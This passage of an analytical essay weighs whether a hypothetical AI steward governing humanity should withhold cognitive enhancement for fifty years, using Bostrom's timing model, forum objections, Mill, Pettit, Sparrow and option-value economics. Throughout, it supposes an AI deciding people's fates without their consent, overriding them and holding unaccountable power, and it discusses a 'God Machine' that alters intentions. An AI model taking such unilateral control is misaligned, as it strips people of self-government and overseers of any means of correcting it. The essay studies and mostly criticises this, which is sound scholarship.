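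If the steward also withholds longer life, people's remaining life expectancy is 40 years before release and 1,400 after it. In the model, 71% of them would die while waiting, and the delay would be worthwhile only if the present risk were above about 70%. Both figures are too high because the model simplifies the death rate. At today's rate, about 3.1 billion people would die in fifty years, or closer to 40% of the population. That number will rise as the population ages, although some of the dead will be people not yet born. Even a 40% threshold would be more than twenty times the threshold for a steward that supplies medicine.

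Most of the welfare cost of delay therefore comes from withholding medicine. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fits a steward that withholds everything, because its people have a fatal condition. If the steward has already cured ageing, enhancement is more like an optional operation on a healthy patient, who can wait for a better surgeon.

### Would the steward's own figures justify fifty years?

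Even if the steward supplied medicine, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% would not quite justify the delay under this way of counting. The present risk would have to be above just under 1.9%, a slightly higher threshold than if the delay removed all the risk. The full fifty years would be justified only if enhancement made life less than about 35% better.

A shorter delay could still be worthwhile. A risk that falls tenfold in fifty years falls by about 4.5% a year. In the first year, that reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.045 percentage points, while people lose about 0.036% of their expected welfare by going without enhancement, so waiting is barely worthwhile. Each later year removes less risk, and after about six years the safety gain is smaller than the welfare loss. If the steward also withheld medicine, people would lose nearly 0.8% of their expected welfare from a year's delay,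 even at the real death rate, so it should release the treatment at once.

These results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. Some people have a pure time preference, meaning they value a benefit less simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a good year fifty years from now is worth less than a quarter of a good year today. The table shows the present risk above which a fifty-year delay is worthwhile, again assuming that the delay removes all the risk.

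| Enhanced life compared with ordinary life | Medicine supplied, no discounting | Medicine supplied, 3% discounting | Medicine withheld, no discounting | Medicine withheld, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% better | 0.3% | 7% | 69% | 46% |
| Twice as good | 1.8% | 39% | 70% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 3.2% | 71% | 71% | 88% |

If the steward supplies medicine, discounting makes delay much harder to justify. The first 50 years are a small part of a 1,400-year life, but they hold 78% of its value to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year. If enhancement would double the quality of life, going without it for those years would be a large loss to that person, and withheld medicine would no longer account for most of the loss from delay. Withheld medicine would still account for most of it if enhancement made life only 10% better.

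If the steward withholds medicine, discounting can favour either delay or early release. When enhanced life is only slightly better, most of the benefit of early release is extra centuries of life, which an impatient person hardly values, so discounting favours delay. But when enhanced life is ten times as good, an impatient person wants it soon, so discounting favours early release. Bostrom found the same reversal for superintelligence. He also found that the effect of quality levels off, as it does here. However good enhanced life was, a patient person with access to medicine would prefer to wait if the risk were above 3.5%, their chance of dying during the delay.

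The calculation so far treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Many people would disagree, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year count for less than the one before. With his middle setting and no discounting, the thresholds for a doubling in quality fall from 1.8% to 1.3% and from 70% to 59%. So people who dislike gambling with their lives should accept somewhat longer delays, but the gap between the two policies remains large.

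### Can a steward separate medicine from enhancement?

Separating the two is harder in Bostrom's case, because he expects the great medical advances to come from the superintelligence itself. Weaker AI might help, but new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. He did test the effect of death rates falling to one in 1,400 before the launch. In a scenario with a 50% starting risk, this lengthened the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to almost 15 with a lower discount rate.

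In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely a medical breakthrough was without superintelligence. Another, quetzal_rainbow, proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He added that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

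An AI steward could bring this about, because it already exists and could develop the medicine itself. The line between repair and enhancement would still be hard to draw in the brain. One of Bostrom's examples of a future treatment is regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease. The same method might also add neurons to a healthy brain, so the steward would have to decide where repair ends, and might be tempted to withhold the method altogether. Because withholding medicine does so much harm, the steward should accept some risk of unauthorised enhancement to treat dementia.

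### Who pays most for a delay?

Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch, because they may not survive a long wait. People whose lives are going badly now have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. The best delay is therefore shorter on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

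Very old people seem to value extra time highly even when they are ill. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This counts against the view, which some people hold, that further years add little to a life after about seventy. That view would favour a longer delay, since the old would have little left to gain and the young would have a normal lifespan to lose. Bostrom suspects that it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would cure.

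Free medicine would remove most of the conflict between old and young. With a yearly death rate of one in 1,400, even a sixty-year-old would have a 96% chance of surviving a fifty-year delay. The strongest complaint would then come from people whom enhancement would help and whose lives are still poor for reasons medicine cannot cure. The steward could reduce their loss by improving their lives in other ways while they wait.

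### Counting people who do not exist yet

The timing model uses a person-affecting view, on which the value of an outcome depends on how it affects existing people. On an impersonal view, the number of future people and the quality of their lives also matter. The two views can lead to very different conclusions about delay.

The classic impersonal argument comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). The group of galaxies around our own contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential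 risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

At that rate, fifty years of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by only one in twenty million. The steward's reduction of nine in a thousand would justify waiting about nine million years. The welfare of people alive today barely affects the result, which is a reason to distrust the view as well as to take extinction seriously.

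The impersonal view favours whichever choice leads to the lowest total risk, which is not always the steward. If TsviBT's guess that ten years of delay adds about a percentage point of risk still held under a steward, a fifty-year delay would add more risk than it removed. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so foreclosure might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

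*Astronomical Waste* said that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today benefit from advanced technology only if they live to see it. Bostrom's later paper works this point out in detail and leaves the impersonal analysis for another time. The later paper often favours speed, which surprised some readers because Bostrom is known for warning about extinction.

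Most people probably hold some mix of the two views. One commenter on the forum rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they thought only of themselves.

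The same test applies to the steward's fifty years. If the steward supplies medicine and people do not discount the future, the full delay lowers their expected welfare by just under 1% compared with immediate release. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations could accept that, if the delay does lower the total risk. If the steward withholds medicine, the loss in the model is about 70%, a sacrifice very few people would make for strangers who may never be born. Supplying medicine therefore saves lives and also brings the two moral views much closer to agreement.

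### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström not only objects to the numbers but also accuses Bostrom of ignoring future generations and of counting people's well-being while neglecting what they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd if someone offered them a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He also wants informed consent. Unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

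On the forum, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, saying that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He treated the world's survival as a matter for the missing impersonal analysis. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world through better explanations and perhaps cognitive enhancement. If he is right, the wish to understand the world is a reason not to withhold enhancement, and a model that counts only years and their quality may leave it out.

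On consent, Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not establish when a steward may act on the result. Releasing an enhancement exposes everyone to a danger and withholding it denies everyone a benefit, so consent matters to both decisions.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring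 whether there are any. This is a convincing reason not to use the person-affecting thresholds alone. It matters less if the steward supplies medicine, because even weak concern for the future is then enough to justify a delay that lowers total risk.

The commenter cousin_it noticed that the model treats death as the worst possible result. An AI that obeyed only a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Enhancement could lead to something similar if a small group of enhanced people captured the steward. If this outcome were as bad as an enhanced life is good, both thresholds would be halved, to about 0.9% and 35%. The steward's 1% risk would then be just high enough to justify fifty years of delay, as long as the steward supplied medicine.

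Another objection concerned a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of extinction can also be read as the expected share of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought that almost everyone would find the second bargain horrifying, and that the first is worse because it would probably leave no future generations. Bostrom answered that he had never meant 97% to be an "acceptable" risk, only the limit below which life expectancy rises. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. However, the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which weakens his defence.

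Häggström and Kulveit both worry that people will use the paper to support a reckless policy, then retreat to its modest assumptions when challenged. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that this was plausible. He has said that the person-affecting view is only one element of the more complex view he would endorse all things considered, and the paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The thresholds for enhancement need the same caution. A threshold of 70% means that, in the model, withholding medicine for fifty years would be about as bad for people alive today as taking a 69% chance of killing everyone. It does not mean that a steward may take that chance.

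## What do people lose in self-government while an AI decides?

If the steward cures every disease, makes everybody rich and withholds only strong enhancement, a fifty-year delay reduces welfare only slightly. But people still live under a decision about their own minds that they did not make, and this loss of agency is *A* in the earlier sum.

People could object that the steward overrides them for their own good, which is paternalism, or that it restricts them to protect others when the danger does not warrant it. They could also object that they live at the steward's discretion, however well it treats them, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. Even a complete answer to the charge of paternalism might leave the charge of domination unanswered.

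### Overriding people for their own good

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel adults only to prevent harm to others. It may argue or plead with them for their own good, but never force them, because "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." An adult who takes a treatment to become more intelligent is plainly exercising that sovereignty, but parents who select an embryo are not, because they are choosing for somebody else.

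Mill also considered a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, an official may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him go, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and whole peoples he thought unready for liberty. If the steward's only worry were that the treatment might drive some people mad, Mill would let it only publish the odds.

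The steward in the fifty-year case gives a different reason for the delay, that somebody might destroy civilisation. If that is its real reason, the delay is not paternalistic. Value drift is a mixed case because it is a personal risk when one person's values shift, but a majority whose values shift can outvote everybody else.

### Restricting people to protect others

Mill's harm principle allows restrictions that protect others, but he did not think a risk to others always justifies one. He was especially wary of restrictions meant to prevent crime because, as *On Liberty* points out, almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be said to make some crime easier. Greater intelligence makes nearly every crime easier, along with nearly everything else people do. In the earlier example of eight attempts a year, the steward would restrict eight billion people because of about eight of them.

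Mill's example of a useful but dangerous product was poison. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for honest purposes. He proposed instead that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, and sometimes require a witness. This would hardly hinder honest buyers, but it would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. A steward could similarly offer the treatment openly, register everyone who took it and monitor the materials needed to make weapons. Mill would also have put special restrictions on people convicted of drunken violence, but not on other drinkers.

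These precautions work mainly because criminals fear being caught. They would do little to stop Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act even at the cost of their own lives, and a register would be useless if nobody survived to consult it. The harm principle can therefore permit a security delay, but the steward must show that the danger is real and that no lighter precaution would deal with it.

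### Living at another's discretion

By Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes arbitrary power as power that a stronger party can use at its own discretion and without accountability. The stronger party can dominate without ever using this power.

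Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to a superintelligence that wishes people well. The pets of kind owners are still pets, and people who depended on such an AI would have reason to flatter it in case its mood changed. Democratic governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens can contest what they do and, as a last resort, overthrow them, whereas nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks people would be unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to, even if it were certain never to want to.

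A security delay can therefore pass Mill's test and fail Pettit's. A parliament and a steward might each impose the same fifty-year delay for the same good reason. If citizens stop believing the reason after five years, they can vote the parliament out, but they can only ask the steward to reconsider.

Sparrow concludes that people should not build such an AI. In the fifty-year case it already exists, so the question is how much the delay adds to its domination. If enhanced people still could not overrule the steward, it would dominate them after release as well. The delay therefore reduces freedom in Pettit's sense only if the treatment would have brought people closer to parity with the steward. Withholding a few IQ points adds almost nothing to the domination, while withholding strong enhancement may prolong it by fifty years. Unfortunately, the security case for delay is also strongest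 for enhancements that would bring people near parity.

A vote to wait would help, as long as people could reverse it. Mill thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because we respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice gives up all future use of it. A vote that bound people for fifty years would be a milder case of this, and it would also bind people not yet born.

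### Enfeeblement and the capacity to care

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about what he calls human enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he warned that as machines take over more work, people may gradually lose the knowledge they need to run their own civilisation, becoming "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thought the remedy had to be cultural as well as technical, and had to make people value autonomy and ability.

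Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose something more basic than knowledge, namely their capacity to care. Caring here means being involved in the world so that some things matter more than others. It need not be admirable, since drug cartels care about their business. Rousse divides it into four skills:

- **Receptivity** is being open to concerns that a person did not plan for, as in falling in love.
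- **Articulation** is turning a vague unease into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against something they had long suffered.
- **Commitment under uncertainty** is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee.
- **Coordination** is making requests and promises, and repairing things when they go wrong.

People keep these skills only by practising them. An AI that drafts every argument, settles every dispute and always recommends the best option would leave them few chances to practise. On this account, an AI steward that decided about enhancement by itself would deprive people of an unusually important chance. They would not have to work out what they feared or hoped for, or commit to a risky choice and live with it.

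Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. Whether people who rely on machines measurably lose skills is a separate question. The argument bears more on how the steward behaves from day to day than on the delay itself. A steward could withhold the treatment and still leave people to run their towns, quarrel and make their own mistakes. It could also release the treatment and then do everything for a population of geniuses, who might end up caring about very little, so early release would not by itself prevent enfeeblement in Rousse's sense.

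Rousse also draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that good caregivers support the growing independence of the person they look after. A steward could meet this standard by using the delay to prepare people to take over the decision.

### Could any guardian satisfy beings far less able than itself?

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* approaches the problem through seven imaginary memoirs in which humans serve ants and try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Conitzer asks whether any version would count as a success for the ants.

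In the first memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants but never develop science, so they are helpless when disease kills the colonies. In the second, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm the animals and release them beside the colonies. In three more memoirs, the humans face more careful restrictions. In one they may study disease but not act on what they learn, in another they may only pass on information, and in the third they may take only actions that ants would recognise. Each time, a fungus spreads that the humans understand and could stop, but they cannot explain infection to an ant and are forbidden to use an antifungal.

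The last two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they colonise the galaxy to protect the ants but treat the Ant Hill as sacred, so the ants stay on Earth, unchanged and safe. In the other, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be the same kind of creature.

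Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement between a guardian and its wards. A guardian that does only what its wards understand fails to give them most of the help it could, but if it does more than that, they have no real say in what it does. An AI steward that protects people perfectly while withholding enhancement resembles the guardians of the sacred Ant Hill, and some people might be content with that.

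But Conitzer assumes that nobody enhances the ants or, in the real case, the humans. This assumption rules out the one change that could give the weaker party a say. People could answer the council's question about themselves if some of them became able to understand the options and reported back. Everyone else would have to decide whether the reports came from better understanding or from altered values.

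The comparison with ants may also exaggerate the gap between people and the AI, because people can easily understand the claim that a few geniuses might build a terrible weapon, whereas ants cannot understand infection. Conitzer considers an AI whose conclusions people could follow only with great effort and help, but sees little reason to expect superintelligence to stop at that level. If the steward did stop there, people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions without enhancement, and they would lose less self-government during the delay.

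### People can feel more capable without gaining power

Today's chatbots are far from being stewards, but they show how people feel when they rely on a capable AI every day. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. Between April and June 2025, the main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and later interviewed them again remotely. In each country, four participants also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative so the researchers could compare their accounts.

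Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. They credited AI with helping them do tasks, think clearly, manage emotions and deal with other people. One woman's chatbot promised her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it with ten hours left before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

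Many of the same people feared losing abilities. One man who was tempted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". Participants also reported fewer gains in dealing with large systems and institutions than in other parts of life, and generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or technology. A German actor described feeling powerless about what AI would do to society.

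The sample was small and mostly keen users, and interviews cannot show that AI caused the gains people described. Google, which makes one of the chatbots they used, funded the research, and the published findings did not cover human enhancement. The interviews still give a reason to be careful with Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. As Sparrow notes, the test assumes that people judge their own relationships accurately. People under a helpful steward might feel stronger every year without gaining any power over its decisions, so high approval ratings would not show that they were free.

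### The case for accepting the loss

People already live under rules from institutions that know more than they do, such as central banks. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this works because a central bank publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators and can have its leaders replaced. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on outsiders being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves, so Rost expects them to fail together when the institution is an AI far beyond human understanding.

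The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a less demanding standard, on which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand the authority's reasoning if they can assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of rule by AI, but the record of a delay is very hard to assess. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, the steward may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. By the steward's own estimate, immediate release would have gone well anyway in 99 out of 100 cases.

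People could learn more from the steward's other forecasts. If it gave a one-in-a-hundred chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, about ten should happen. If about that many did, people would have a reason to trust its honesty and judgement in general, though this could not confirm a forecast about something that has never happened before.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against people's interests would have to allow the attacks, while an AI that could act against them would stop the attacks, which Luck considers clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons,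 but is not confident that a friendly AI would interfere only for those reasons.

Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some arbitrary power over their children, because removing it all would damage care and intimacy. This supports having a guardian but not a long delay, because parents' power normally shrinks as their children grow up. A parent who stopped a child from growing up for safety's sake would need a much stronger excuse than an ordinary protective parent.

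Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend a more intrusive guardian, an imaginary "God Machine" that monitors every mind and changes a person's intention only when they are about to do something terrible, such as murder or torture. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that sparing the victims would justify the freedom lost. An elected assembly could review its rules, although the machine would stop members from permitting the murder of innocent people. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), had already objected that a machine able to change one intention could change any other, so its subjects would be like slaves whose kind master happens to leave them alone.

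A steward with a God Machine could release enhancement immediately and block only attempts to cause a catastrophe. This would be far better than withholding enhancement from billions of people if freedom means having many options, but it could be worse if freedom means not living at someone else's discretion, because the steward would gain power over people's thoughts.

Many people may not want enhancement. Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who wants to stay in a room stays there freely, even if the door is locked without their knowledge. By the same reasoning, a person who would have refused enhancement anyway has lost little. But everyone knows about a public delay, and some people who didn't want enhancement will change their minds while it is unavailable. The loss is greatest for those who wanted it from the start, even if they are a minority.

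The strongest argument for accepting the loss is that a catastrophe would end self-government along with everything else. Suppose people can expect to live 1,400 more years, and that release would make them fully self-governing. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would add nearly 13 years to each person's life expectancy. If a 50-year delay achieved this, it would reduce their expected years of self-government only if they lost more than about a quarter of their self-government during the delay. Nobody can measure that fraction, and if domination removes self-government entirely, as some may think, people would lose 50 years of it to gain 13. Counting future generations strengthens the case for safety, unless the delay also risks making their dependence permanent.

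### Does release repay the loss?

Even with the best medicine, about 280 million people would die during the fifty years, and no later benefit could make up for what they had lost.

Survivors with centuries left to live could still do the work that enhancement made possible, and could perhaps regain neglected skills by practising them. But they could not recover their say in what had happened meanwhile, including the laws people lived under and the design of the treatment, even if they went on to live long and happy lives.

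Enhancement might let the survivors check the steward's reasons for the first time. If they agreed with those reasons, they would know that it had judged well, but they would still not have made the decision themselves, just as a patient who is grateful for an operation did not consent to it if the surgeon never asked. The enhancement might also have caused their agreement. The steward should therefore count the loss of self-government against every year it waits, even if it is sure that people will eventually thank it.

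## Does waiting keep more options open?

Every year of delay deprives people of some welfare and some self-government. Defenders of delay can answer that the steward can still release a withheld treatment later, whereas nobody can undo a disaster. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this argument holds and how much weight it deserves. Their later work on pollution shows why the argument does not settle whether to delay enhancement.

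### The value of deciding later

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a Paris ring road that threatened public forests.

Suppose such a road would bring benefits worth 10 in its first few years. After that, it is equally likely to be worth 60, if people turn out to care little about the forest, or −40, if they come to treasure it. Building now is worth 20 on average (10, plus half of 60, minus half of 40). A planner who waits to find out, and builds only if people care little, gives up the first 10 but avoids any chance of losing 40. Waiting is worth 30 on average (half of 60), so it is better than building now, even though building now would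 also bring a net benefit on average.

A planner who replaced the unknown figures with their averages would miss this. The road's later value would look like 10, and the planner would see no reason to give up the early benefits. Henry proved that planning by averages leads to irreversible decisions more often than is best, even for people who are indifferent to risk.

Option value is what the averages leave out: the extra worth of a choice that leaves a later, better-informed choice open. In the model set out by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it amounts to

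E[max(*R*, *H*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*H*])

where *R* and *H* are the later values of building the road and keeping the forest, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term people choose after hearing the news, and in the second they choose before. The difference in the road example is 30 − 10 = 20. It can never be negative, because people are free to ignore the news.

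The OECD lists three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. Even when all three hold, waiting may not be best. If the road brought 25 in its first years instead of 10, building at once would be worth 35, and waiting would still be worth only 30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused an earlier critic of confusing option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action.

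### When waiting is irreversible too

In the road example, waiting removes no options, since people can still build the road later. Pollution is a harder case. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Some pollutants stay in the environment for decades, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But there is also a reason to wait, because cutting emissions often means buying equipment that has no other use, and nobody can get that money back if the pollutant turns out to be fairly harmless.

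Kolstad (1996) analysed the tension between these two effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Pindyck (1998) summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's, in which pollution is permanent, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. If people can recover the whole cost of cutting emissions, then the faster they expect to learn, the less they should pollute at first, much as Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests. If they cannot recover all of it, uncertainty can favour polluting either more or less at first.

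A small change in the facts can reverse the answer. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a $2 billion programme that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30. Waiting the ten years is better by $87 million if 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, but acting at once is better by $162 million if only 1% does.

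In Pindyck's 2006 review of global warming studies, those that left out the possibility of a catastrophe tended to support waiting before cutting emissions. Studies that included it could support early cuts, but only if pollution made a catastrophe much more likely. If a catastrophe were equally likely however much people polluted, they would do better to enjoy the benefits of polluting while they could. Pindyck knew of no rule of thumb that would settle such cases.

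Enhancement also involves two kinds of irreversibility, since catastrophe and foreclosure would both be permanent. Pindyck's point about catastrophe applies here too, so a danger that is the same with or without the treatment, such as an asteroid nobody could deflect, is no reason to postpone enhancement.

### A one-year wait

None of these economists wrote about human enhancement. The following example is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative.

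Suppose enhancement, if safe, brings a benefit of *b* a year for *N* years. There is a chance *p* that it is not safe, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and causes a disaster with a loss of *L*. If people wait one year, they will find out for certain whether it is safe, but there is a chance *f* that enhancement becomes impossible during that year.

Releasing now is worth (1 − *p*)*bN* − *pL* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b*(*N* − 1), because people benefit only if the treatment is both safe and still available, and they have it for one year less. They never suffer the disaster, since they don't release a treatment they know to be dangerous. Waiting therefore wins if

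*pL* > (1 − *p*) · *b* · [1 + *f*(*N* − 1)]

The left-hand side is the expected harm that waiting avoids. The right-hand side is what waiting loses if the treatment was safe all along, which is one year's benefit for certain and, with probability *f*, the benefit of all the other years.

Suppose *N* is 100, *b* is 1, *L* is 1,000 and *p* is 1%, so the disaster is ten times as large as the whole benefit of enhancement. Releasing now is then worth 89. Waiting is worth 98 if there is no chance of foreclosure, and 93 if *f* is 5%. Once *f* passes about 9%, waiting is worth less than releasing now, and at 20% it is worth 78. A modest chance of foreclosure can therefore outweigh the risk of a much worse disaster, if the disaster is unlikely enough. Estimating *f* would require a different kind of evidence, about how relying on a steward for a long time affects people.

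Even for someone who cares about distant generations, *f* matters alongside the risk of extinction, because those generations would lose enhancement too. When *N* is very large, the single lost year is negligible, and waiting is better roughly when *f* is less than *p* multiplied by *L*/(*bN*), the ratio of the loss from disaster to the loss from never having enhancement. *f* has to be below about 10% if the disaster is ten times as bad as losing enhancement for good, and below about 1% if they are equally bad. Counting more generations makes both losses larger, so it favours waiting only if it increases the loss from disaster by a greater proportion.

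If the answer takes *T* years instead of one, the bracket becomes [*T* + *f*(*N* − *T*)]. With the first set of numbers and no risk of foreclosure, the longest worthwhile wait is about ten years, far short of the steward's fifty. Fifty years looks more reasonable if the steward supplies medicine that lets people live another 1,400 years. If enhancement would make those lives 10% better and a disaster would end them, the full wait is worthwhile when the chance of foreclosure over the fifty years is below about 7%, or roughly one in 700 a year. If enhancement would make those lives twice as good, fifty years is too long even with no risk of foreclosure.

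### What would a delay have to teach?

In this example, the whole advantage of waiting comes from what people learn. If they learn nothing during the year, they face the same 1% risk with one year less to enjoy the treatment. Even if *f* is zero, waiting is then worth 88 instead of 98, which is slightly less than releasing at once. Fisher likewise argues that the option to postpone an investment is valuable only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting.

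If *L* were above 9,900, releasing the treatment would be a bad bet, and people who had learned nothing new would have to decline it again every year. That would amount to refusing the treatment, and nobody could justify the refusal by saying that it kept the option open.

A delay can also be useful even if nobody learns more about the treatment, as long as somebody uses the time to make the world safer. The steward in the fifty-year case plans to do this by building defences. But unless people found out whether the defences worked, they would be no better able to judge the risk at the end of the delay than at the beginning.

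What they learn must also be reliable enough to change their decision. Suppose a year of research can correctly identify 90% of dangerous treatments and 90% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 treatments like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the research would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. A flagged treatment would therefore have only about an 8% chance of being dangerous. With the example's numbers, releasing the treatment is worthwhile at any risk below 9%, so people should release it whatever the research finds, and the year would be wasted.

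| How often the verdict is right | Chance that a flagged treatment is dangerous | Waiting wins if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 8.2% |
| 95% | 16% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 8% | never |

Whether people could learn this much during a delay depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which people can do without taking the irreversible step, from dependent learning, which requires taking at least part of it. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. When learning is dependent, the case for taking part of the step now is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann add that much then depends on how much of the step people must take before they learn anything useful.

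People could learn some of what they need to know about enhancement without enhancing anyone. The steward could test its defences with mock attacks, and researchers could study people who are already exceptionally intelligent. But nobody can find out whether a treatment changes people's values unless somebody takes it. A strict delay, in which no one is enhanced, would leave the most important question about value drift unanswered for fifty years. A trial with volunteers might answer it, although some changes could take years to appear.

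Rare malice is much harder to measure, since there would almost certainly be no attempt to destroy civilisation during a small trial, even if the treatment had doubled the rate of such attempts. The steward could measure the rate directly only by releasing the treatment so widely that the release itself would carry much of the risk. It would be safer to build defences that worked at any plausible rate.

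People also need to be able to understand the answer. Unenhanced people could see that a mock attack had failed. They would find it harder to judge whether a volunteer whose politics had changed was wiser or merely different, and they might be unable to follow the steward's argument that some new kind of weapon was impossible. If only the steward can understand the findings, delay makes its later choice better informed, but people still have to trust its account of what it has learned. At least a few people may therefore need to be enhanced before humans can understand some of the findings that would justify ending the delay.

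### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a far longer pause, known as the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then work out what is valuable before doing anything vast and irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Ord suggests this could take "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill perhaps a million years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

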